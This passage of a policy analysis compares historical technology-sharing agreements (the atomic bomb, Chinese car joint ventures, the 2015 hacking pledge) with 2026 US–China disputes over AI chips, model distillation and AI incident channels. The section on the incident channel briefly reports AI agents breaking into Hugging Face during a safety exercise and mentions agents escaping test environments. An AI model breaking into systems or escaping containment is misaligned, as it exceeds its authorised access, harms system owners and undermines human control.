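*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested Powell's mechanism and several remedies with 470 participants at Nanjing Audit University in China. Participants played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner each time, and those in the first three versions of the experiment earned about $10 on average.

Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. A "rising" player proposed a division, and a "declining" player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and 30% in the second.

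Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so theory predicts a fight every time. In another version, the declining player had a 70% chance of winning in the first stage, which reduced the value of fighting to 9 tokens, an amount the rising player could match. In the two-round example above, the later chance changes instead.

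| Version | Does theory predict a first-stage fight? | How often players fought in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes | 56.6% |
| First-stage winning chance of 70% | No | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second-stage offer is binding | No | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages first | Yes | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | Yes | 37.4% |
| A fight costs 9 tokens | No | 26.8% |
| A fight costs 1 token | Yes | 71.8% |

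The differences from the baseline are all statistically significant and mostly in the predicted direction, but far smaller than theory implies. Declining players had good reason to be suspicious, because rising players in the baseline offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and only 0.47 in the second. Rising players could announce their second-stage offer in advance, but these announcements had no measurable effect unless they were binding.

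Binding offers helped only when they were generous enough. Rising players offered fewer than 11 tokens in total 42% of the time, and about 60% of those offers led to a fight, compared with 32% of larger ones. When rising players could commit, declining players earned 11.8 tokens a round instead of 10.2, but rising players earned no more than before.

Messages and repeated dealings reduced fighting, even though in theory neither should have any effect here. Many pairs who could exchange messages seem to have settled on an equal split, either 10 tokens followed by none or 5 in each stage. This is encouraging for negotiators, but students playing for about $10 may trust each other more readily than two intelligence services would.

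Power also shifted automatically in the experiment, whatever the players agreed. Abbink and colleagues expect fights to be more common when concessions themselves cause the shift, as they would in a technology transfer, but they haven't tested this. Unlike the declining players, an owner can keep its technology and so prevent the part of the shift that a transfer would cause.

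## What earlier technology agreements did to theft

Real technology agreements involve higher stakes than a student experiment, but nobody can repeat them with one condition changed. There is enough evidence to compare three: Anglo-American cooperation on the atomic bomb, the joint ventures through which foreign firms gained access to the Chinese market, and a 2015 promise by the United States and China not to steal companies' secrets by hacking.

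| Agreement | What it offered the rival | What the rival could still steal | Who could withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | Research results and a part in the project | Much of the know-how for building plants | In practice, either government | American cut-off in 1946, British bomb in 1952, new agreement in 1958 |
| Chinese joint ventures, from the 1980s | Shared rights to make existing products in China | Newer technology that the foreign firm kept back | Either firm, but the foreign one would lose sales | Modest gains in quality, and continuing allegations of theft |
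| US–China undertaking, 2015 | No technology, but less risk of sanctions | Everything | Either government | Fewer detected intrusions, then American allegations of a breach |

### Sharing the atomic bomb

In August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The United States built the large plants and bore most of the cost, because building them on both sides of the Atlantic would have wasted wartime resources. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) commits the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. An AI owner would want much the same promises from a rival.

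Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange information fully. Information about designing, building and running large plants could be shared only under special arrangements, and only if that helped finish the bomb sooner. Britain therefore ended the war knowing a good deal about how a bomb worked but much less about how to produce plutonium for one.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill put in writing that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, a State Department adviser on atomic energy, later described what became of this promise.

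In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers again called for "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help building plutonium reactors. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its projects at home during the war and was now entitled to the information. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant anything more. American officials also worried about helping to build the reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

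Congress ended the argument over sharing atomic information by passing the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred officials from giving most of it to other countries. Few members of Congress knew about the secret Quebec Agreement with Britain, so most did not realise that the act broke a president's promise.

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946, the two countries split new supplies equally, and Britain accumulated far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Attlee complained that the Americans were willing to cooperate on raw materials, where they benefited, but much less on information. In November 1947, the United States decided to reopen negotiations, mainly to get more of the ore.

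Under the arrangement of January 1948, the United States received most of the available ore and agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as its law allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending Britain's right to be consulted before the Americans used the bomb. Arneson acknowledged that the United States continued to share less than Britain wanted. The Americans had resumed negotiating to get the ore, so Britain had less to bargain with once its stockpile was gone.

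After the cut-off, British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, then tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The following year, Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, and Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement.

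This sequence fits a result in *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022), where a leader may refuse dual-use technology to a laggard that is far behind but share it with one that has nearly caught up. However, the leader in that model fears the laggard's arms, whereas the United States hardly feared Britain's. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had also given the United States a new reason to pool work with an ally.

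The Soviet Union was a wartime ally too, but it had no comparable sharing agreement and spied on the project. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, three years before the first British test. It also put far more resources into its programme than Britain did, so theft was only part of the reason it tested a bomb sooner.

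Fuchs had gone to the United States with the British team that joined the Manhattan Project under the Quebec Agreement. Sharing with an ally had therefore given the Soviet Union a spy inside the project, although Soviet intelligence also had American sources.

The United States withheld its technology from the Soviet Union, which stole it. But it also withheld most of what Britain wanted between 1946 and 1958, and no British operation on the Soviet scale has come to light. Britain duplicated the American work at great expense instead. Its reliance on American protection probably restrained it more than access to the technology did.

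### Technology in return for market access

For decades, a foreign carmaker that wanted to produce and sell cars in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese firm and could own no more than half of it. The foreign firm typically contributed existing models and know-how, and the Chinese firm contributed money and factories. Economists call this exchange of technology for market access *quid pro quo*.

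When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it promised to stop making technology transfer a condition of market access. Prescott (2015) writes in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* that the promise was hard to enforce because negotiations were secret and individual firms had little reason to complain. BMW, for example, entered China through an equally owned joint venture in 2003.

Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015), in *Quid Pro Quo*, estimated how the policy affected innovation worldwide. In their model, a company can use the same design in many countries at once, so its willingness to invest in a new design depends on the profits it expects from all those countries. Because they couldn't observe how much technology each deal required companies to transfer, they worked backwards from data on foreign investment in China to the demands that would have produced that investment in the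 model.

By their estimates, companies in advanced countries had about 5% less accumulated technology in 2010 than they would have had without the policy, and more than half of the technology that Chinese firms owned had come from foreign firms. Both figures depend on the model used, but the first points to a loss that most settlement models leave out. Those models assume that the technology to be divided already exists, but an owner that expects to give up part of an invention may never make it.

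Foreign firms accepted these deals partly because the rights they transferred applied only in China. Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott examined patents in China that Chinese and foreign partners owned jointly. In virtually every case, either there was no matching patent abroad or the foreign partner held it alone. General Motors' partner SAIC could share the rights to make a car in China, but it couldn't use them to compete with General Motors in the United States.

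The model also predicts that China would have kept the policy even if advanced countries had imposed the same terms on Chinese firms. China had a lot of foreign technology to gain and little of its own to lose, so retaliation in kind would have been a weak threat.

*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023) measured what Chinese carmakers learned from their foreign partners. It used ratings of malfunctions and driving experience for nearly every car model produced in China from 2001 to 2014, and compared 12 Chinese carmakers that had foreign partners with seven that had none. Malfunction rates in Chinese firms' own models fell by more than 75% over the period. These rates were 65% higher than those of joint-venture models in 2001 and 33% higher in 2014.

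All Chinese carmakers could have improved for reasons unrelated to joint ventures, so the researchers looked for strengths that foreign firms shared with their Chinese partners. BMW's cars in China had strong engines, for example, while Toyota's used little fuel. If the Chinese partners were learning, BMW's partner should have made cars with unusually good engines, and Toyota's should have made unusually fuel-efficient cars. Comparing strengths within each model also ruled out the possibility that better foreign firms had simply chosen better partners.

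When a joint-venture model scored one standard deviation higher on an aspect of quality, the Chinese partner's own models scored 0.087 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models. Among ventures that began after 2000, the partners' strengths were not similar at first but became more alike over time, which is consistent with learning.

Formal sales of technology explain little of this, since only 27 of more than 10,000 patent transfers in the Chinese car industry came from a joint venture. Employees carried knowledge when they moved from a joint venture to the Chinese partner, and the two often used the same parts suppliers. The additional movement of workers could account for up to 54% of the learning, and shared suppliers for up to 65%. The two estimates must overlap, because they total more than 100%.

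The partnerships explain only a small part of the overall progress. The published version of *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) attributes to the partnerships 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own models, relative to models from Chinese firms without foreign partners. The draft instead estimated the resulting increase in the partners' profits, at 1.02–3.49% between 2007 and 2014.

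These small effects are consistent with the estimate that more than half of Chinese firms' technology came from abroad. The estimate covers technology that Chinese firms had the rights to use, while the car study measures what they learned to do in their own factories, beyond what the whole industry learned. A firm can use a technology for years without learning how to reproduce it. General Motors ran a factory with Toyota in the United States from 1984 to 2010 but largely failed to spread Toyota's methods to its other American plants.

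Neither study measures theft, so neither can show whether the joint ventures reduced it. In March 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative concluded that China used ownership limits and administrative approvals to press American firms for technology. It accused China of stealing from American firms at the same time, by conducting and supporting intrusions into their computer networks. As Camacho and colleagues point out, the term "forced technology transfer" can cover both practices, although a firm consents to a joint venture and not to a theft.

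China rejected these findings in a September 2018 white paper. Its government said that foreign firms had entered partnerships voluntarily, under contracts that benefited both sides, and that it had not forced them to transfer technology. It also denied supporting commercial hacking.

If the allegations of theft are true, it isn't surprising that joint ventures failed to stop it. They covered particular products, often existing ones, so newer technology was still worth stealing. A foreign firm that suspected a theft also had little power to punish it. General Motors sold more than 30% of its vehicles in China in 2014, so leaving the country would have hurt the company badly. An AI company that earned a third of its revenue in a rival's country would find it just as hard to cut the rival off.

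### The 2015 promise not to hack for profit

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (The White House, *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States*, 2015). The undertaking involved no technology transfer. The two countries also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for problems with requests for help over cybercrime.

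The agreement's wording had large gaps. It covered theft through computers but not theft by bribing an employee, and it left out espionage for military or political purposes. A government could also deny knowing what hackers on its territory were doing. The text set no penalty for a breach.

The Obama administration (2015) stated that the United States did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain, so by its own account it was giving up nothing. It could, however, offer China relief from a threat. Newspapers had reported that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies, and a week before Xi's visit Obama warned of measures that would strain relations.

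The best public evidence on what followed comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It counts 262 successful intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Of the intrusions, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected organisations elsewhere. The table combines monthly figures from Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* with the law and security site Lawfare's reading of FireEye's chart.

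| Date | Active intrusions per month | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 | A month before the first American indictments of Chinese military hackers |
| July 2015 | 40 | Two months before the undertaking |
| From autumn 2015 | Fewer than 10 | After the undertaking |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 | Eight months after the undertaking |

Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cites FireEye's figure of an overall 90% fall in two years, and reports that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. But almost half of the decline came before July 2015. The rest came within months of the threatened sanctions, the negotiations and the summit, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. FireEye suggests that a drop just before Xi's visit may have been meant to avoid bad publicity.

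The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* says the decline coincided with the undertaking, but there are several other explanations. Xi was centralising China's military hacking and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which may have included hacking for private customers. Security companies had also exposed Chinese hacking groups in 2013, forcing some to replace their tools.

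The American indictment of five military officers in May 2014 fits the start of the decline better than the undertaking does. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to this case. The officers were unlikely ever to face an American court, but the indictment showed that investigators could identify individual hackers, which could have made the rival think it was more likely to be caught.

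Intrusions also fell across the 25 other countries in the data combined, which a promise between the United States and China can't easily explain. FireEye's monthly chart combines all the countries, so it doesn't show whether intrusions in the United States fell more sharply after September 2015.

Some of the apparent decline may also reflect hackers hiding their intrusions better. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, mostly among its own customers, and it described the remaining threat as more focused and calculated. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms involved in making semiconductors or the chemicals for them, although FireEye did not observe them taking any data.

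Such cases don't necessarily show a breach of the undertaking. Several intruders were interested in navigation software or American military projects, which could serve either a company or an army. FireEye notes that outsiders often can't tell which without knowing what happened to the data. The same problem would arise with a stolen AI model, which a government could use for intelligence work and also pass to a company.

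American officials later accused China of breaking the promise, including a senior National Security Agency official in November 2018. The next month, the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals with a long hacking campaign against technology and other companies, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations. The campaign had reportedly begun well before 2015, so the promise may have failed to stop some of the hacking even while the overall count was falling.

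By 2018, the two countries were also fighting over tariffs, and a government that already faces penalties has less to lose by stealing. That makes it hard to tell whether the promise failed because China never meant to keep it or because the threat behind it had weakened. The decline is consistent with the idea that a believable penalty can reduce theft without any sharing of technology. But the decline was in the number of intrusions, which doesn't show what the hackers took, and a single theft of model weights could matter more than hundreds of ordinary break-ins.

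### How model weights differ from bombs and cars

Stolen information about the atomic bomb could not produce a weapon without uranium or plutonium. More than four years passed between Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb and the Soviet test, because the Soviet Union first had to build reactors and process the material. A rival that steals model weights, however, may already own enough chips to run the model within days. An owner that discovered the theft would then have little time to withhold supplies.

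The earlier technologies were also harder to use in secret. American aircraft detected radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and anyone could buy a Chinese car and examine it. A rival can run a stolen AI model inside a closed building without showing anyone the results.

National borders would also protect AI companies less than they protected foreign carmakers. General Motors would notice if its partner began selling copies of its cars in the United States, and it could sue in an American court. A company that used licensed weights to write software or design a product could sell the result abroad without revealing which model it had used. Hosted access would let the model's owner see more of that use, but none of the three agreements offered anything like it. They therefore provide little evidence on whether a rival would accept being able to use a technology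 without getting a copy of it.

Training know-how has more in common with the earlier technologies, because it moves with skilled people. Fuchs carried bomb designs out of Los Alamos, and former joint-venture employees helped Chinese carmakers improve their own cars.

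## Chips, model access and copying between the United States and China

The 2015 pledge on hacking gave China no technology. A decade later, the United States began licensing the sale of some advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but few of the chips arrived. As of December 2026, neither government has publicly agreed to let the other use a leading model, or to share its weights or the know-how behind it, but they have begun to discuss the dangers of AI.

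| What could change hands | What the two sides allow | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's H200 chip | American licences, and a small number of Chinese import approvals | Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Nvidia's newer chips | The United States bans sales to China | Chinese buyers depend on smugglers |
| Rented computing power outside China | Legal for Chinese companies until November 2026 | Large providers now need an American licence for the chips |
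| Leading American models | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China | American accusations of large-scale distillation |
| Warnings about AI incidents | Both governments agreed to set up a channel | No public details of how it will work |

### What the United States offered

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began selling a weakened chip called the H20 in China in late 2023, because American rules kept its better chips out. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In return, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot* (2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported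 that autumn, which would make the government's share only about $7.5 million. Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter was $57 billion.

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026, and began to judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

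- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures, including screening of their own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to pass through the United States, where they faced a 25% tariff.

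The American government kept its ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips without giving up the American lead. They were selling older chips to China partly to keep it dependent on American supply, which would also give the United States something to withhold.

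### How few chips arrived

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence figures for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), more than 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

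By May, about ten companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

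Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. The figure covers the whole Hopper family, which includes the H200. Divided among the 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong, it would come to $4,000 each, about a third of the list price of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that Chinese companies were ordering at the time. Most of the stockpile therefore can't have been part of that quarter's sales.

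On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped all shipments of these chips to China, but gave no reason. Huang had resigned the week before, after reports of a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspected the executive of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. The Chinese government denied having tried to spy on him.

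According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". A Chinese buyer that had planned around the H200 would have seen its main American advocate leave, its supplier withdraw and the advocate return within a month.

Nvidia could afford to stop the licensed sales. They made up about 2% of its revenue for the quarter, and Nvidia executive Colette Kress said that demand for its newest chips exceeded supply. General Motors had far more to lose by leaving China.

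### Why China held back

Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government was limiting purchases. Besides the applications for H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the weaker graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than a quarter of what the United States had approved. The officials wanted companies to train models on the H200s and preferably run them on Chinese chips.

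Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). So the November halt explains little of the shortfall.

Fear of a cut-off could help explain the import limits, which CNA attributes to concern about dependence on American technology. The United States had already stopped H20 sales once, and the H200 licences lasted less than a year before shipments ended. But fear of a cut-off alone would give a government reason to buy as many chips as possible while it could, because chips keep working after delivery. Some large Chinese companies apparently did this with earlier chips and are believed to hold big stockpiles.

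The import limits make more sense as support for Chinese chipmakers, which need customers now if they are to replace Nvidia later. The government may still want its own chip industry because it fears a cut-off, but ordinary protection of local companies would produce the same policy. Chinese media also reported that officials had told state bodies to avoid Nvidia chips because of security concerns. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these three motives apart. The distinction between training and running models fits both fear of a cut-off and protection of local companies, since Chinese chips can already run many models but are weaker for training.

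The policy puts China at a disadvantage. The memory company CXMT has begun making an advanced type of memory that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

### Smuggled and rented chips

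Somebody paid for a smuggled chip, and Nvidia may have received the full price, so the chip is not stolen in the usual sense. But the American government loses control of it, and therefore has a stronger interest in preventing smuggling than Nvidia does. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies only after the scandal broke.

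Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's AI computing power. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Huang testified that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

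The unofficial price of a server with eight H200s in mainland China had risen to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, when the United States still banned the chip. The price should have fallen if legal sales had replaced smuggling. American approval was not enough to lower it while the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. But the increase doesn't prove that legal sales fail to reduce smuggling, because few legal chips had arrived and demand for AI had grown. Some H200s reached mainland buyers through intermediaries, and these buyers may have been getting around Chinese limits rather than American ones.

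Even if China could import H200 chips in large numbers, smugglers would probably still have a market for Blackwell chips. A Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan, over three times as much as an H200 server, so smugglers who lost the H200 trade could still earn a lot from Blackwell chips. Similarly, licensing AI weights would probably leave demand for stolen copies of newer models.

Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power from data centres in other countries, and the Institute for Progress estimates that these rentals made up nearly a quarter of their supply. This was the nearest thing to large-scale hosted access between the two countries. Smuggling continued, although there might have been more of it without the rentals.

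On 16 November 2026, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some buyers. The rule tightens control over chips but formally removes an export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced and the Trump administration had said it would not enforce.

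Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow. Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed because they have no other business to pay for scarce chips.

### Closed models and distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Access proved insecure for foreigners in general in June 2026, when they temporarily lost access to Anthropic models. The United States improvised exemptions for trusted partners, and the suspension was later reversed.

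American companies and agencies say Chinese laboratories have used the models anyway to train their own. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports most of the figures in the table below, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes the American government's accusation.

| Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
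|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Three Chinese laboratories | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Seven Chinese laboratories in all since February | No comparable total |
| US security agencies, 8 September | Six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot | "Industrial-scale" campaigns |
| OpenAI, 30 September | A campaign since July, with a core group linked to Moonshot | Related activity by more than 15,000 users |
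| Unnamed sources quoted by The Information | DeepSeek and Moonshot | Heavy use of answers from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model |

Nobody has published the account records or training data that outsiders would need to check these claims. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which issued the September advisory, may have evidence of their own that they can't release. The companies have an interest in the outcome because they compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic also argues for tighter controls on China. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

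The numbers also measure attempts to collect answers, not how much ability a model gained from them. Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Similar answers from two models don't prove copying either. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, is one of the models that allegedly drew on Astra. If that unverified claim is true, distillation would help explain why free models trail closed ones by only about three months.

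Public documents are better evidence that distillation is common in China, though they don't show that any particular accusation is true. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments to industry. Its report, carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, notes that the practice is not illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

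A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called US accusations of AI distillation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

Chinese officials had been less absolute in private. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice. It said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as theft, which the 2015 undertaking also left partly unclear. The present allegations mostly concern breaches of a company's terms of service, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's terms generally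 prohibit customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

Better defences seem to have worked for Anthropic. The company says early evidence shows that distillers collected about 90% to 99% less data, and that it often closed accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. People quoted by The Information said that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If they are right, each company's security spending partly moves the problem to its competitors, and the companies together would gain from a common standard.

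### Talks about danger

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to begin a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed on a separate channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the announcement, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

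Recent incidents had made the need for an incident channel clearer. In July, hundreds of AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent breaking into systems in either country would likely prompt a warning. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events, and then have to agree on how serious an event must be to warrant a warning.

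Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

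Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, and the Chinese summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI. The next day, Trump announced the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

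None of this transfers capability. A warning that an agent has escaped its test environment helps the other side defend itself but reveals little about how to build the agent. Sharing testing methods comes closer to doing so, because a good test for dangerous abilities can also guide someone who wants to develop them. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

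Trust is also a problem for the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, but a government could call a deliberate attack an accident. The victim would have to judge the claim with much less evidence than that government has, knowing that the government had reason to lie.

### Why neither side wants a larger transfer

Some American lawmakers oppose transfers because they think a lead in AI compounds. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a hearing in January 2026 that AI improves other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). This is an argument for a high growth factor. In April, he and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee accused China of relying on smuggling, distillation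 and remote access, and called for ending China's access to American and allied technology.

Other Americans expect a slower process. Rhodium Group places Huang among those who see AI helping to develop AI as a normal step in progress. They argue that sales keep China dependent on American chips, while bans speed up its search for alternatives. The dispute over chip sales is therefore largely about the growth factor. People who expect a decisive lead within months see little value in keeping a customer dependent, since the benefits would take years to appear.

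In one Rhodium scenario, the United States closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. It would then have about 12 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. In the other scenario, Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud providers, and the ratio falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. The two ranges meet at 5, so strict controls might gain the United States little by 2030 if China expands its chip production quickly.

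Some also argue that chip controls make it easier for the United States to be cautious. Rhodium describes the view that the United States can slow its own development of dangerous AI only if China slows down too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. Chip controls would let the leader slow the rival without relying on the rival's promise to slow down, but they also make the rival less willing to promise anything.

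The Chinese government objects instead to forms of access that another government can withdraw. It does want American capability, as the demand for chips and the defence of distillation show. Another government can't take back a downloaded model or a set of saved answers. Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, also give capability away by publishing their models' weights. American models are stronger, but Chinese companies can't lawfully buy the best of them, while American companies are free to use the Chinese models.

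### How the record compares with the models

The settlement models predict that two sides will keep arming while they negotiate, and the United States and China have done so. The Commerce Department issued its rule on remote computing three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened to retaliate the next day. The summit still took place. This is weaker support for the models than it looks, because the talks have not divided any contested prize, and two rivals with no prospect of a settlement would behave in much the same way.

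Distillation fits the steal-anyway condition more closely. A laboratory that can't lawfully be a customer loses only an unauthorised account if caught, so even certain detection would deter almost no such laboratory. Anthropic's defences seem to work by making model outputs harder to collect, which reduces the chance of success but doesn't add to the penalty.

The record fits Garfinkel and Skaperdas's account of a valued future in one respect. The American politicians who most strongly expect an AI lead to compound are among those who most oppose sharing it. This is weak evidence for the model, because people who distrust China for other reasons may also find the compounding argument attractive.

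The clearest contradiction is that a laggard never refuses dual-use technology in the basic model of Camacho and colleagues, but China did. It was offered chips that improve both civilian and military AI, and it kept most of them out. The two most likely reasons are that the supply could later be cut off and that China has its own chip industry to protect. The model includes neither, because it treats a transfer as permanent and gives the laggard no industry of its own. It also leaves out disagreement within a side. Chinese companies wanted to buy the chips but their government held them back, while the American government was willing to license sales that Nvidia then stopped.

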